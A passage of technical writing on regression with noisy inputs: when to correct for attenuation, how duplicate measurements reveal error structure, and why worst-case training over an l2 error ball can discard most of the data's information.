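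Whether to correct for attenuation depends mostly on where the model will be used. If new inputs will come from the same instrument with the same random errors, least squares already estimates the right coefficients for predicting from them. If they will be cleaner than the training data, attenuation makes the predictions worse, and a correction is worth considering.

Measuring a few dozen items twice shows how large the errors are. If one of the two readings comes from a much better instrument, the differences also show whether the errors are related to the outcome or to the true value. If the errors average zero and show no such relation, that is a reason to use a correction or an average over random noise. Reasons to use the inflated loss include errors that grow with the outcome, errors that all point the same way, and any suspicion that somebody altered the data on purpose.

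In linear regression with squared loss, the earlier threshold formula gives the radius at which all the weights become zero, which is 1.25 in the example with one input. If the radius needed to cover the errors is close to that threshold, worst-case training will discard most of the information in the data. With hundreds of inputs and independent errors, an ℓ₂ ball large enough to contain the errors will usually be far too cautious even when its radius is well below the threshold.
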